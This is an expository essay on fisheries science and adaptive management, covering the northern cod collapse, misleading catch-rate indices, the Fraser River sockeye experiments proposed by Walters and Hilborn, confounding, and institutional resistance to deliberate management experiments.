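Suppose a manager allows a catch of 20 tonnes from a stock of 100 tonnes, and then changes the quota in proportion to the index. If b is 0.2 and the stock falls to 20 tonnes, the quota falls to 14.5 tonnes. The manager has cut the quota by more than a quarter, but the fleet may now take 72% of the remaining fish.

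Hyperstability can arise because fish bunch together. If 1,000 tonnes of cod spread over 100 square kilometres, there are 10 tonnes in each. If the stock shrinks to 200 tonnes but gathers in 20 square kilometres, there are still 10 tonnes in each, and a captain who knows where to go will notice no difference. A research ship that tows its net at random positions over the original area will come up empty four times out of five, so its average catch falls by 80%, matching the decline in the stock. But the survey result now depends on how many tows happen to hit the crowded patch, so it can fluctuate from year to year.

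Better equipment has a similar effect. Pinhorn's *Catchability in Some of the Major Groundfish Fisheries off the East Coast* found that each unit of fishing effort caught a larger share of the stock as the fleets' technology improved in the 1970s, and that this share was not correlated with the abundance of fish in surveys.

*Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (Rose and Kulka, 1999) describes the decline of cod in the Bonavista corridor, a migration route across the continental shelf north-east of Newfoundland. The corridor held more than 450,000 tonnes of cod in 1990 and less than 25,000 by 1993. But the density of fish within the shoals stayed high until 1992, and the fleet followed the shoals, so anyone judging by catch rates would have thought the fishery was good almost to the end.

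Rose and Kulka also fitted an exponent of 0.53 relating the trawlers' catch rate to the density of fish where they were fishing, not to the size of the stock. If the local density fell by half, the catch rate would fall by about 31%. But the local density hardly fell while the stock was shrinking, so the catch rate was an even poorer guide to the stock than the exponent would suggest.

### The closure

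The scientists discovered their mistake in the autumn of 1988 and confirmed it early in 1989 with another year of data. Under the new estimate, fishing at F0.1 meant a catch of 125,000 tonnes in 1989, less than half the previous quota. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which, according to Baird and colleagues, would leave the stock about the same size a year later. That forecast relied on the new assessment and left no room for error, although the previous assessment had been wrong by two fifths.

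Another mistake came from the surveys, which had found many young cod born in 1986 and 1987 and so raised the estimates of the stock in 1991 and 1992. Those fish largely disappeared from the surveys at the age of five or six. Trawler catch rates had stayed high on a few dense shoals but dropped steeply in 1991. For their last two assessments of 1992, the scientists stopped using catch rates and relied on the surveys alone.

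On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year moratorium on cod fishing. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* calls it the largest layoff in Canadian history, affecting some 40,000 fishers and related workers, nearly 30,000 of them in Newfoundland and Labrador. A union leader from Port Union told the journalist Forward (2026, *In cod we trust*) that a fish plant there had employed about 1,000 people and later reopened as a shrimp plant with 200.

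Most people expected boats to be fishing again by the 1994 season, a House of Commons committee later recalled. But the stock kept shrinking, and in January 1994 the minister closed the fishery indefinitely. That May the government began a $1.9 billion aid programme for the whole Atlantic groundfish industry, according to a timeline by the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador. Canada's Auditor General later told a House of Commons committee that aid and restructuring had cost more than $3 billion in all, and that the industry's critical problems remained.

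### The dispute over the cause

Researchers agree that people caught too many cod, but they disagree about whether anything else contributed to the collapse and how much of the overfishing resulted from bad measurement.

Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing alone caused the collapse. In their account, the fleet wiped out local groups of cod one after another, from north to south, which made it look as if the fish had moved. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, reviewed the research and called excessive fishing the "sole significant cause". Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, looked at six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993 and found no sign that the cause was too few young fish being born.

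Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, believed the fish really had moved. As the north emptied, densities in the south rose to four times their level in the 1980s, and the cod there were northern fish. Some of the changes happened where nobody was fishing. If the fleet had only emptied one place after another, cod would not have built up in the south, and the fish there would have been southern ones.

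Further evidence came from the fish. Cod in cold water make proteins that stop ice crystals from growing in their blood, and cod from further north can make more of them. In the early 1990s, cod from the south could make as much of these proteins as northern cod. They also had as many vertebrae as northern cod, which is more than southern cod normally have.

This is good evidence that the cod moved, but it doesn't rule out fishing as a cause of the collapse. Rose and colleagues think that cold water, a shortage of capelin (the small fish that cod mainly eat) and the long-term effects of fishing on cod behaviour together drove the cod south. There they crowded into places where Canadian and foreign trawlers could easily catch them, so the same number of boats killed a larger share of the stock. If Rose and colleagues are right, this was hybrid change, and a fishing rate based on years when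 the cod were spread out would have been too high once they had gathered.

The size of the natural losses is still uncertain. The latest government assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), estimates that the natural death rate of cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 (at 0.4, a third of the fish die in a year) to a peak of 2.5 (92%) around 1992 to 1994. If that is right, closing the fishery a year or two earlier might not have saved many of them. However, scientists infer natural deaths largely from fish that disappear without turning up in the catch records, so unreported catches can look like natural deaths. The model makes some allowance for this, but the department says it doesn't fully understand what causes the large swings in natural mortality.

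The dispute over catch rates is narrower and more technical. Hutchings and Myers named reliance on them as one of two main causes of the overfishing. They reported that the catch rate varied roughly as the stock size to the power of 0.4 or 0.5, which means it fell more slowly than the stock. Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire repeated the criticism in 1996. They concluded that using commercial catch rates as an index brings a major risk of overestimating a stock, and that managers should aim for lower harvests when assessments are uncertain.

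Murphy and Shelton replied that the curve came from combining data from two fleets, the foreign fleet of the 1960s and the Canadian fleet of the 1980s, which had different catch rates for the same amount of fish. Each fleet's record falls roughly on a straight line, but the lines have different slopes, so a curve fitted through both sets of points doesn't describe either fleet. Murphy and Shelton also found that Hutchings and Myers had missed a decimal point in the records for inshore boats, which made those catch rates ten times too low.

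Murphy and Shelton agree that the assessments of 1982 to 1984 should never have joined the two records, and that doing so inflated the estimates for those years. They reject a constant exponent, but they also agree that the trawlers' catch rate overstated the size of the stock from 1989, when an accurate index mattered most. They suggest that the fleet may have become more effective or that the cod may have packed into a small area.

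In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) re-estimated the historical stock from survey data alone and compared the result with estimates that also used catch rates. The catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. Murphy and Shelton both worked for the department that had made the assessments, which is a reason to read their defence carefully, though the year-by-year detail is hard to dismiss.

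Shelton's conclusion also fits the order of events. Bad measurement can explain the 1988 quota of 266,000 tonnes, but not the 1989 quota, which was 110,000 tonnes above what the usual rule allowed, because the scientists had corrected the estimate by then. In 1986, a scientist named Winters had already argued in a working paper that the assessments had overestimated the stock since the late 1970s. Murphy and Shelton answer that his revised index showed a decline from 1983 to 1985, when the stock was growing. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, raises the further concern that politics influenced the scientific advice.

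### Northern cod in 2026

The moratorium lasted 32 years. The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and raised it to 38,000 in 2025, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. In June 2026 it raised the quota again, to 59,000 tonnes. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) attributes this increase to the stock being in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the moratorium.

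Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. The healthy zone begins at 80% of the spawning stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. That boundary works out to about 475,000 tonnes from the figures in the department's assessment, and the department gives a 70% probability that the stock is above it. In the early 1980s the target was at least 1.2 million tonnes. The old and new figures come from different models, so they aren't exactly comparable, but a stock that counts as healthy today would have been less than half the old target.

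Part of the reason is that the boundary has moved. It depends on how fast cod grow, when they mature and how many die naturally, and changes in some of these have led the department to lower it. The department acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve between assessments by more than the change in the amount of fish would justify. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* goes further and says there has been no meaningful increase in the amount of cod. That is hard to reconcile with the department's current estimates, in which the spawning stock grew by 60% between 2024 and 2026. But as recently as 2025, the Government of Canada's *Contributing to a stronger economy for Newfoundland and Labrador* described the stock as stable since 2017, so most of the evidence for growth is very new.

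The measurements also have problems again. Scientists tag cod and use the number of tags that fishers return to estimate how heavily the stock is fished. Catches have risen since the reopening, but tag returns have not. Taken at face value, the tag returns would mean that fishing was lighter than the catch records and surveys suggest. Nobody knows yet why they haven't risen, but fishers may have become less likely to return tags, or the tagging may miss northern areas where cod seem to be increasing. For now, the department has left all tag data since 2020 out of its model, which stopped the model's past estimates from shifting every time new data came in. The department has also lost its estimate of the recreational catch, which it used to calculate from the same tags, and the 2025 research survey was incomplete.

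The government describes the new quota as a total harvest rate of 12%. A scientist quoted by Forward says that boats take only 5% to 7% of the stock a year, which matches the reported catch for 2025 but not the larger catch allowed in 2026. Rose and colleagues thought that northern cod, one of the least productive of the major cod stocks, could probably sustain a harvest of about 10%, though that is a share of the whole stock, which is larger than the spawning stock alone.

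Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts total removals above 65,000 tonnes, including foreign and recreational catches. The department's closest projection, for a catch of 64,301 tonnes a year, gives a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21% if nobody fished, and a 5% chance that it will be back in the critical zone. These projections assume that capelin stay at their recent levels, although the department says capelin are difficult to predict.

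Before the quota decision, the fishers' union FFAW-Unifor quoted a harvester who had been fishing around Bonavista. He reported strong catch rates into early December, with several boats working the same area and plenty of cod on the sounder. He took this as a sign of how strong the fishing was. He may well be right about the stock, since the surveys also show an upward trend, but boats in the same waters also had strong catch rates in 1990.

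### Cod that mature younger

Fishing can also change the age at which fish mature. Suppose that fishing and natural causes together kill half the large cod each year. A cod that first spawns at seven instead of five then has only one chance in four of surviving the two extra years. If just 18% died each year, it would have two chances in three. Cod that wait grow larger and can lay many more eggs, but under heavy fishing few live long enough to do so. Over several generations, the cod that inherit a tendency to mature early leave more offspring.

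The government's assessment confirms that northern cod matured at a younger age during the collapse. That alone doesn't prove that they evolved, because fish that grow at a different rate may mature at a different age without any genetic change. The water temperature and food supply were also changing.

Esben Olsen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 2004. They estimated the probability that an immature cod of a given age and size would mature within the next year, rather than the average age at maturity. A change in growth alters how many fish reach each size, but it shouldn't by itself alter this probability. They found that cod had become likely to mature at younger ages and smaller sizes, a trend that began well before the collapse and stopped after the moratorium. We would expect this pattern if fishing was causing evolution, but it isn't proof, since temperature or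 poor condition could also affect when a fish of a given size matures, and the study had no genetic data.

Earlier maturity can mislead a manager because it raises the spawning stock, which is the total weight of mature fish, without adding any fish to the sea. If cod start to mature at five instead of six, the spawning stock then includes the five-year-olds. Young, small spawners also produce fewer eggs than old ones, so a tonne of them contributes less to the stock's future.

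### The halibut race

In the Pacific halibut fishery off Alaska and British Columbia, the fishers adapted. An international commission set a catch limit for each area and closed the season when the fleet reached it. This protected the stock reasonably well, but any halibut a boat didn't catch quickly would go to somebody else. So owners bought faster boats and more gear, and newcomers joined the fishery. The commission had to shorten the season to keep the catch within the limit, which made speed even more valuable.

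If 100 boats each catch a tonne a day, a limit of 10,000 tonnes lasts 100 days. With twice as many boats, each catching twice as much, it lasts 25. In British Columbia the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. In the main fishing areas off Alaska, it shrank to a few openings a year, each about 24 hours long. Because there were so few days to fish, crews went out in dangerous weather, and they abandoned lines that kept killing fish.

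The race also made the limit harder to enforce. Closing one day late adds about 1% to the catch in a 100-day season, but 50% in a two-day season. Canada in 1991 and the United States in 1995 instead gave each holder a fixed share of the total catch. Nobody could then gain halibut by hurrying, so the season lengthened to about eight months, even though the halibut and the overall limit were much as before.

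### The anchoveta collapse

Peru's fishery for anchoveta, a small relative of the anchovy used to make fishmeal, was the largest in the world. The catch reached about 12 million tonnes in 1970, although scientists advising the government had estimated that the stock could sustain only 9 or 10 million a year.

Anchoveta depend on cold, nutrient-rich water that rises along the coast. During an El Niño, warm water spreads over it and the food supply fails. When a strong El Niño began in 1972, the fish retreated into the remaining strips of cool water close to the shore. They were so densely packed there that the boats had exceptionally good catches for a few weeks, much as the trawlers did on the last shoals of northern cod. Hardly any young fish were replacing the ones the boats took. The catch fell below 5 million tonnes in 1972 and to around 2 million in 1973.

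The blame is hard to divide between El Niño and fishing. The stock had survived earlier El Niños, including one in 1957 and 1958, when the fishery was still small, so the warm water alone probably would not have destroyed it. Heavy fishing had continued for several years before 1972 without a collapse, so fishing alone may not have destroyed it either, at least not that quickly. The most likely explanation is that fishing had left too few older fish to carry the population through a year or two with almost no young. A catch that the stock could sustain in ordinary years was then too high for an El Niño year, and by the time the catches showed this, the boats had already taken much of the spawning stock. Peru's catches did not come close to their former level again until the 1990s.

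## Why is watching the results not enough to learn how a system responds?

Peru's catch records can't show how much of the anchoveta collapse came from fishing and how much from El Niño, because the warm water reached a stock that boats had already been fishing hard for years. More records of the same kind would not have helped, since somebody has to reduce fishing to find out how a stock behaves when it is fished less.

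In passive adaptive management, managers act on their current best guess, watch the results and update the guess. In active adaptive management, they also count what an action would teach them as one of its benefits, so they may choose an action that their current model ranks second. Parma, Amarasekare and colleagues, in *What Can Adaptive Management Do for Our Fish, Forests, Food, and Biodiversity?*, distinguish the two by whether learning is itself a goal. A manager who revises the quota after every season but never chooses a quota in order to learn from it is still passive.

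In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that the controller of an unfamiliar machine has to steer it and find out how it responds, and that every action does some of both. He called this *dual control*. The two jobs can conflict, because a controller that holds the machine perfectly steady learns little about how the machine would respond to a push.

Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, applied dual control to salmon. Their simplest model is a straight line:

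ln(recruits per spawner) = α − β × spawners + noise

Recruits are the adult offspring that come back, counted before anyone catches them. The number α describes how well the fish breed without crowding, and β describes how fast crowding makes things worse. Each year supplies one point for fitting the line. If the number of spawners hardly varies, all the points lie in one place and lines of many different slopes fit them equally well. The standard error of β is roughly

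σ / (s√n)

where σ is the size of the noise, s is the spread in the number of spawners and n is the number of years. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the number of spawners varies by about 0.1 million. After 30 years the error is 0.91, twice the slope of 0.44 that Walters and Hilborn estimated for the Fraser River. If the number had varied by 1 million, the error would be 0.09. Watching the steady fishery would take 3,000 years to match that.

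### The Fraser River proposal

Most sockeye salmon in British Columbia's Fraser River return from the sea at age four, spawn and die. Several of the river's populations have one very large run every four years. Walters and Hilborn studied the other three years of the cycle, when managers were letting about 1 million fish spawn. The managers apparently believed that more fish would run short of space and oxygen on the spawning grounds.

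Two standard curves describe how crowding among spawning salmon might affect the number of surviving offspring. In the Ricker curve, crowding eventually does so much damage that extra spawners reduce the total, while in the Beverton-Holt curve the total levels off but never falls. *Does Over-Escapement Cause Salmon Stock Collapse?* (Walters, LeBlond and Riddell, 2004) explains that under both curves, each spawner in a large run produces fewer surviving offspring. Seeing that decline in the data therefore doesn't show which curve applies.

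Walters and Hilborn found that both curves fitted the Fraser record about equally well. The table below uses their parameters, with fish in millions. The last column shows how many years of data are needed before the gap between the curves is twice its standard error, if chance typically raises or lowers the number of recruits by a factor of about 1.6.

| Spawners | Recruits (Ricker) | Recruits (Beverton-Holt) | Years of data needed |
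|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1,400 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 560 |
| 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 120 |
| 3.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 15 |
| 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 4 |

In recent off-cycle years, the fleet had caught too many fish for spawner numbers to reach the level where the curves separate. Managers could find out which curve was right only by reducing fishing. A manager who trusted the Ricker curve would have no reason to do that, since under that curve the best catches come from about 1.6 million spawners.

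Walters and Hilborn compared three trials with the existing policy. They gave the Ricker curve a 70% chance of being right, to reflect the common worry about overcrowding, and simulated future catches under each curve. After a trial, the manager would switch to the best number of spawners for whichever curve the results supported. The totals are in millions of fish, with later catches discounted by about 1% a year. The last column is the average of the totals under the two curves, weighted by their 70% and 30% chances.

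| Spawners allowed | Catch if Ricker is right | Catch if Beverton-Holt is right | Expected catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million indefinitely | 77.2 | 92.4 | 81.8 |
| 1.5 million for 15 years | 77.8 | 108.2 | 86.9 |
| 2.0 million for 5 years | 75.4 | 110.9 | 86.1 |
| 3.0 million for 3 years | 71.7 | 110.6 | 83.4 |

All three trials do better than changing nothing. The mildest does so even if the Ricker curve is right, because 1 million spawners was too few under either curve. Part of its gain comes from correcting that mistake rather than from learning. By these totals, the trial with 2 million becomes the better choice once the chance that the Ricker curve is right falls below about 53%. Walters and Hilborn give 40% in their summary, but that doesn't follow from their figures.

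The lengths of the trials are the weak point. Walters and Hilborn chose them partly by playing a game in which one of them ran simulations from a secretly chosen curve and the other tried to identify it. They warn that an overconfident manager could pick a trial so short that the fishery loses fish and the manager learns nothing, and they may have made this mistake themselves. Five years at 2 million spawners would be enough to tell the curves apart only if chance changed the number of recruits by no more than about 10% a year. *Collaborative Development of Escapement Strategies for Fraser River Sockeye* (Pestal, Ryall and Cass, 2008) reports that most observations in individual Fraser stocks range from 1 to 20 recruits per spawner. The total for the river should vary less, but probably still by much more than 10%.

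A bigger change, to 4 million spawners, would have required only about four years of data, but since only a little over 4 million fish were returning, managers would have had to close the fishery almost completely. Walters concluded in 1986 that small adjustments are a poor compromise, because they annoy the fleet and their effects cannot be distinguished from the noise. In the optimisation studies available by then, the best policy was either a large, informative change or no deliberate change at all. But a manager who holds everything steady knows less each year, because rivers and oceans change and old data gradually go out of date.

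### What a trial is worth

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that rebuilding a stock would add 10 units to every later year's catch. A five-year trial would show whether it does, but would reduce the catch by 3 units a year, or 15 in total. With a 30-year horizon, 25 years remain after the trial, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 10 × 25 = 75 units. The trial is worth running even though there is a 70% chance that rebuilding won't increase the catch and the 15 units will be lost.

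The 75 units depend on the manager acting on the result. If the fleet would block rebuilding regardless of what the trial showed, the information would be worth nothing.

Discounting shrinks the gain much more than the cost, because the cost comes first. At 3% a year, the gain is worth 45 units today and the cost 14. At 10% they are worth 17 and 11, and at about 14.5% they are equal. A slower response lowers this break-even rate. If the stock needed ten more years to rebuild after the trial, the rate would be just under 6%. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, notes that fish and other vertebrates usually take at least a decade or two to show their full response, and that management experiments rarely look worthwhile at the rates of 3% or more that economic planners usually apply.

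*Retrospective analysis of harvest management performance* estimates that, with better knowledge, sockeye catches on the Fraser and in Bristol Bay, Alaska, might have been at least two to four times as large since 1950. Most of the gain would have come from knowing the best average number of spawners. Knowing in advance which years would be good or bad would probably have added only 2% to 5%, so forecasting was worth far less than understanding how the stock responds. But these figures rely on hindsight and on average curves that are still uncertain for some stocks.

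All such calculations also assume that one of the candidate explanations is right. In the late 1980s, researchers considered experiments on Pacific halibut to find out whether the environment or the size of the spawning stock was driving a cycle in the number of young fish. Ten years later the apparent cycle had broken down, and Parma and colleagues report that the new data contradicted every explanation the researchers had thought plausible. The experiments would have failed because the researchers had designed them to choose among those explanations.

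### Causes that move together

Two causes are *confounded* when they have changed together, so that the record can't separate their effects. In the Great Lakes, lake trout collapsed after fishing increased sharply and the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish, invaded at about the same time. Suppose the trout fell by 60%. In one model, fishing might account for 50 percentage points of the fall and lampreys for 10, and in another it might be the reverse. Both models fit the record. But if managers poisoned every lamprey, the first would predict a recovery of 10 points and the second 50.

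Saying that both causes matter doesn't help much because, as Walters points out, it makes the effect of a lamprey programme more uncertain than if lampreys were known to be the main cause or not a cause at all.

In the Florida Everglades, wading bird numbers fell after people drained part of the wetland and changed how water flowed through the rest. When Walters wrote, researchers were building detailed models of how the birds respond to water, and he expected the models to show that these changes could explain the decline. But the birds may also have moved to more attractive nesting places along the Atlantic coast, or bred less successfully because of changes in the estuaries and Florida Bay. A model of the wetland can't rule out causes outside the wetland. If the birds left for better nesting places, restoring the water might not bring them back.

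More detail can make a model worse. Each added process has numbers that must be estimated, often from little data, and the modeller can usually find reasonable values that make the whole model fit. Errors also multiply. To predict how many one-year-old fish each adult produces, a modeller multiplies the number of eggs by the survival rates of eggs, fry and older juveniles. If each of these four numbers is 20% too high, the prediction is more than twice the true value.

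Deliberate variation can separate the effects of causes that have changed at the same time. Off British Columbia, the survival of hatchery salmon at sea has declined since the mid-1970s. Hatcheries were releasing more fish, which may have competed for food, but ocean conditions also changed. If hatcheries alternated large and small releases on a schedule fixed in advance, there would be no reason to expect worse ocean conditions in the years of large releases.

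The Fraser later became an example of confounding. In 1987 Canada's fisheries department began letting more sockeye spawn, and Pestal and colleagues report that the fleets' share of the run fell from an average of 78% in the 1980s to 37% after 2000. The number of spawners rose, but the total run showed no lasting increase. Somebody who believed the Ricker curve could blame crowding. However, recruits per spawner were also falling over those years, and Pestal and colleagues think the runs would probably have grown if that ratio had held steady. Either curve also predicts fewer recruits per spawner when more fish spawn, so the trend alone can't show how much of the fall came from the environment.

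Walters and colleagues found in the records of 21 sockeye and two pink salmon stocks in British Columbia that very large spawning runs had produced fewer recruits per spawner but nothing like a collapse. This is evidence against the worst fears about overcrowding, but it doesn't establish the best number of spawners. For Quesnel Lake fish, estimates of that number in 2008 ranged from 930,000 to 2.4 million.

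### What a stable model leaves unknown

Retraining can get stuck in the same way. The video platform described earlier settled at θ = 1.333, although 2 would have been more profitable. Once it has settled, it observes a demand of 1.333 every month. At least three explanations fit those observations:

- Seeing more cooking videos gives people a taste for them, and demand is 1 + 0.25θ. The best θ is 2.
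- People don't react, and demand is always 1.333. The best θ is 1.333.
- People tire of cooking videos, and demand is 1.667 − 0.25θ. The best θ is about 1.11.

Observing a million more users or ten more years at the same θ would not distinguish these possibilities. One month at θ = 2 would, because demand would be 1.5, 1.333 or 1.167, depending on which is true. If people turned out not to react, that month would cost the platform 0.222 in profit.

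The platform tried other values while moving from 0 to 1.333, and a developer who had kept those early batches could estimate the response from them. But ordinary retraining uses only the latest batch. If tastes were also drifting during those months, the developer could not separate the drift from the response using the early data alone.

Walters described the same trap in fisheries, where passive management can keep a fish stock at an equilibrium that is unproductive and uninformative. Parma and colleagues give an example from forest conservation. In a simulation, reserves of about 100 hectares gave Leadbeater's possum, a rare Australian marsupial, the best chance of survival, but under other assumptions the best size ranged from 25 hectares upwards. If planners made every reserve 100 hectares, an ecologist a century later could see how well that size had worked but not whether another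 would have been better. Creating reserves of several sizes would answer the question, though some would probably be the wrong size.

Reinforcement learning programs do try different actions on purpose, but mostly in simulators. Chapman and colleagues describe adaptive management projects for water releases from a dam on the Tallapoosa River, duck hunting in the United States, and horseshoe crab harvests in Delaware Bay. They classify the learning in all three as passive. They suggest that reinforcement learning could help even when managers can't tell from the data which model is right, because a program could train in many different simulations. On the Fraser, such a program might find a number of spawners that does reasonably well under either curve. But it could not discover which curve is right, because whoever wrote each simulation would have had to choose a curve for it.

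### When a pilot is too small

Biologists at Canada's fisheries department responded to Walters and Hilborn's proposal by suggesting a cheaper pilot, which would change the number of spawners at only one or a few sites and hardly affect the commercial fishery. The pilot could show whether crowding reduces the number of young fish a site produces.

Walters and Hilborn objected that much of the benefit might come from fish spreading to other sites. Many of the Fraser's historical spawning grounds were empty, and salmon might recolonise them only if numbers rose across the whole river. A surplus at a single site might produce only a few strays, too scattered to find mates.

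Their evidence came from another species, pink salmon. Early in the twentieth century, a landslide blocked these fish from the upper Fraser and almost eliminated them there. In the early 1950s, observers saw a few thousand spawning in one upriver tributary. By the late 1980s, several million were returning to the upper river. Pink salmon live for two years, so growth of about 50% per generation would explain the increase. Researchers who began a five-year study in 1952 might have found fewer than 10,000 fish at the end and concluded that little was happening.

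Online companies face a similar problem in A/B tests. Comparing users who have a new feature with users who don't correctly measures the feature's effect only if the feature doesn't affect the second group. Statisticians call such an effect *interference*. Suppose 1,000 sellers share 10,000 sales a day on a website, and a new AI tool for writing advertisements makes buyers twice as likely to choose a seller who has it. If the company gives the tool to ten sellers, each makes about 20 sales a day while the others make about 10. The test suggests that the tool doubles sales. But if every seller gets the tool, each makes 10 sales a day again, because the number of buyers hasn't changed.

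A test can also miss an effect that appears only at scale, as the salmon pilot might have done. If a lender tries a looser threshold on 1% of applicants, brokers have little reason to start coaching people to pass, but they might start once the threshold applied to everyone. A lender who used the test to choose τ, the allowance for people's reactions in performative risk control, would set τ too low.

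Companies can reduce interference by randomising whole cities instead of individuals, or by switching an entire market back and forth between versions. Both methods leave much less data. A company in 50 cities has only 50 units to compare, even if it has 50 million users. Neither method captures a response that takes longer than the test or spreads between cities.

Small trials work well when the units are separate. Walters recommends fishing some parts of a resource harder and others more lightly, provided that the parts respond alike and boats can move easily between them, which keeps the total catch about the same. Weather and ocean conditions affect all the parts together, so comparing the parts removes one of the main sources of confounding. The problem with the Fraser pilot was that managers also needed to learn how fish spread between sites.

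### What the record can rule out

Models and historical data can still be useful. On the Kootenai River, which flows through Montana and British Columbia, white sturgeon stopped producing enough young after the Libby Dam was built. There were three plausible causes: the dam had reduced summer flows, it had trapped nutrients, and the fish had lost backwater habitat on the floodplain downstream.

Walters and Josh Korman built a model to work out when the sturgeon's failure should have begun under each explanation. It should have begun many years earlier than it did if the loss of backwaters was the cause, and several years later if the loss of nutrients was. Only the reduction in summer flows matched the timing, so managers could avoid spending money on fertilising the river or rebuilding backwaters for the sturgeon's sake.

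This worked because the three causes would have taken effect at different times. In the Great Lakes, fishing and lampreys increased together, so no similar calculation could separate their effects. The Kootenai model also only eliminated two explanations. It could not show how much extra water the sturgeon need, or whether there was a fourth cause. To find out, managers would have to release more water in spring and summer, and Walters expected this to harm a rainbow trout fishery that had developed in the cold, steady flow below the dam.

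## Why have institutions resisted deliberate experiments?

The Kootenai model ruled out all but one explanation, which only a trial on the river could test further. Many adaptive management projects reach this stage, but few get past it. By 1997, Walters had taken part in 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large-scale experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two others, the planners couldn't identify a practical experiment. The remaining 16 either had ended without a visible product or were still refining their models.

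Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, reports more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most never led to an experimental programme, and the handful that did had serious problems with monitoring.

These counts come from Walters, the field's leading advocate, and his standard is strict. He equates adaptive management with experimental management, so a manager who learned a good deal from careful monitoring without running an experiment would count as a failure.

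Rist, Campbell and Frost (2012), in *Adaptive management*, reviewed 187 papers from 2009 that used the term. More than half recommended the approach, usually in passing, but only 15 reported applying it. Nine of the 15 reported success and one reported failure. Two of the 15 were computer simulations, and none compared its results with what another approach would have achieved. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found 1,336 articles, of which 61 claimed to practise adaptive management. Those 61 described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data.

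These shares support Walters's view that people talk about adaptive management far more than they use it. They are not success rates, because a paper that only recommends adaptive management isn't a failed experiment.

Rist and colleagues are less convinced by the usual explanations. They argue that cost, institutional barriers and difficult stakeholders hamper all resource management, and note that none of the 15 papers named costs or stakeholder groups as an obstacle. The lack of such mentions is weak evidence, because a project that opponents had stopped would not be among the 15. The details of the projects suggest that opposition does matter. Five field projects compared contrasting treatments, all without competing demands on the resource. None of the seven studies with competing demands reported such a comparison.

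### More modelling instead of a trial

In seven of Walters's 25 cases, agencies spent years after the first model collecting data and building more detailed models. At one workshop, an agency representative called the models "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace. More detail can't separate the effects of causes that have changed together, as in the Everglades. But modelling doesn't require anybody to give up fish or electricity, and it keeps researchers employed.

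Suppose managers want to know how long a flood must last to kill the trees that have invaded a river bank since a dam was built. The historical record might contain one huge flood that killed most of the plants and one short flood that did little. Researchers could study how roots respond to a lack of oxygen, how moving water damages stems, and how weakened trees resist disease, but they would still have to work out how these effects combine. Managers could instead measure the combined effect directly by flooding a few stretches of bank for different lengths of time. This would also make some of the other research unnecessary, at least for this decision.

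Walters complains that some scientist will offer to measure any relationship, however difficult, if the grant is large enough. Administrators can't tell which offers are unrealistic until several projects have failed. Walters would prefer to involve these scientists in designing the experiment, since it would create contrasting conditions for them to study. The scientists also have a fair point, which Walters lists among the open questions. Knowing why trees die might help on other rivers, whereas the results of a flooding trial might apply to only one.

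### The cost of admitting doubt

Agency staff commonly told Walters that they had to present options with confidence to keep their credibility with politicians. Fisheries scientists also worried that the fleet would use any uncertainty in their estimates to argue for a larger quota. Suppose they estimate that a stock is between 200,000 and 600,000 tonnes, and the rule is to catch 18% of it. The middle of the range gives a quota of 72,000 tonnes, but the fleet could use the top to ask for 108,000. The scientists may therefore report a narrower range than their data justify. That might protect the fish this year, but managers who claim to know the size of a stock and how it responds to fishing can't easily ask for an experiment to find out.

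The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that politicians usually promote a reform as certain to work, which gives them good reason to avoid any evaluation that might show it has failed. He suggested that they instead stress the seriousness of the problem and promise to try a second remedy if the first doesn't work.

One of Campbell's examples was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Road deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown. But the state had acted because 1955 was an unusually bad year, and deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Campbell recommended introducing reforms in stages, so that places still waiting could serve as a comparison, and allocating scarce benefits by lottery.

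Governments still find it difficult to run deliberate experiments. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (2025) reports that Norwegian agencies found it easier to roll out a programme on a large scale, despite its uncertain effects, than to introduce it gradually and study it. Policymakers wanted to show they could act and worried that the public would dislike randomisation.

### The Columbia River water budget

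Young salmon swim down the Columbia River to the sea. Dams slow the river, which lengthens the journey and gives predators more time to catch the fish. Dam operators therefore began releasing extra water in spring, under a policy called the water budget. By 1997 the releases were costing more than $40 million a year in lost power production, and nobody knew how much they helped.

Walters found it hard to imagine a more poorly planned experiment. Survival at sea, hatchery practices, salmon habitat and other uses of the water were all changing at the same time. If the number of returning adults rose by 30% after the policy began, the extra water might have caused the whole increase. It might also have had no effect while conditions at sea improved, or raised returns by 60% while conditions at sea got worse. Ten more years of the same policy would cost another $400 million without showing which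 explanation was right.

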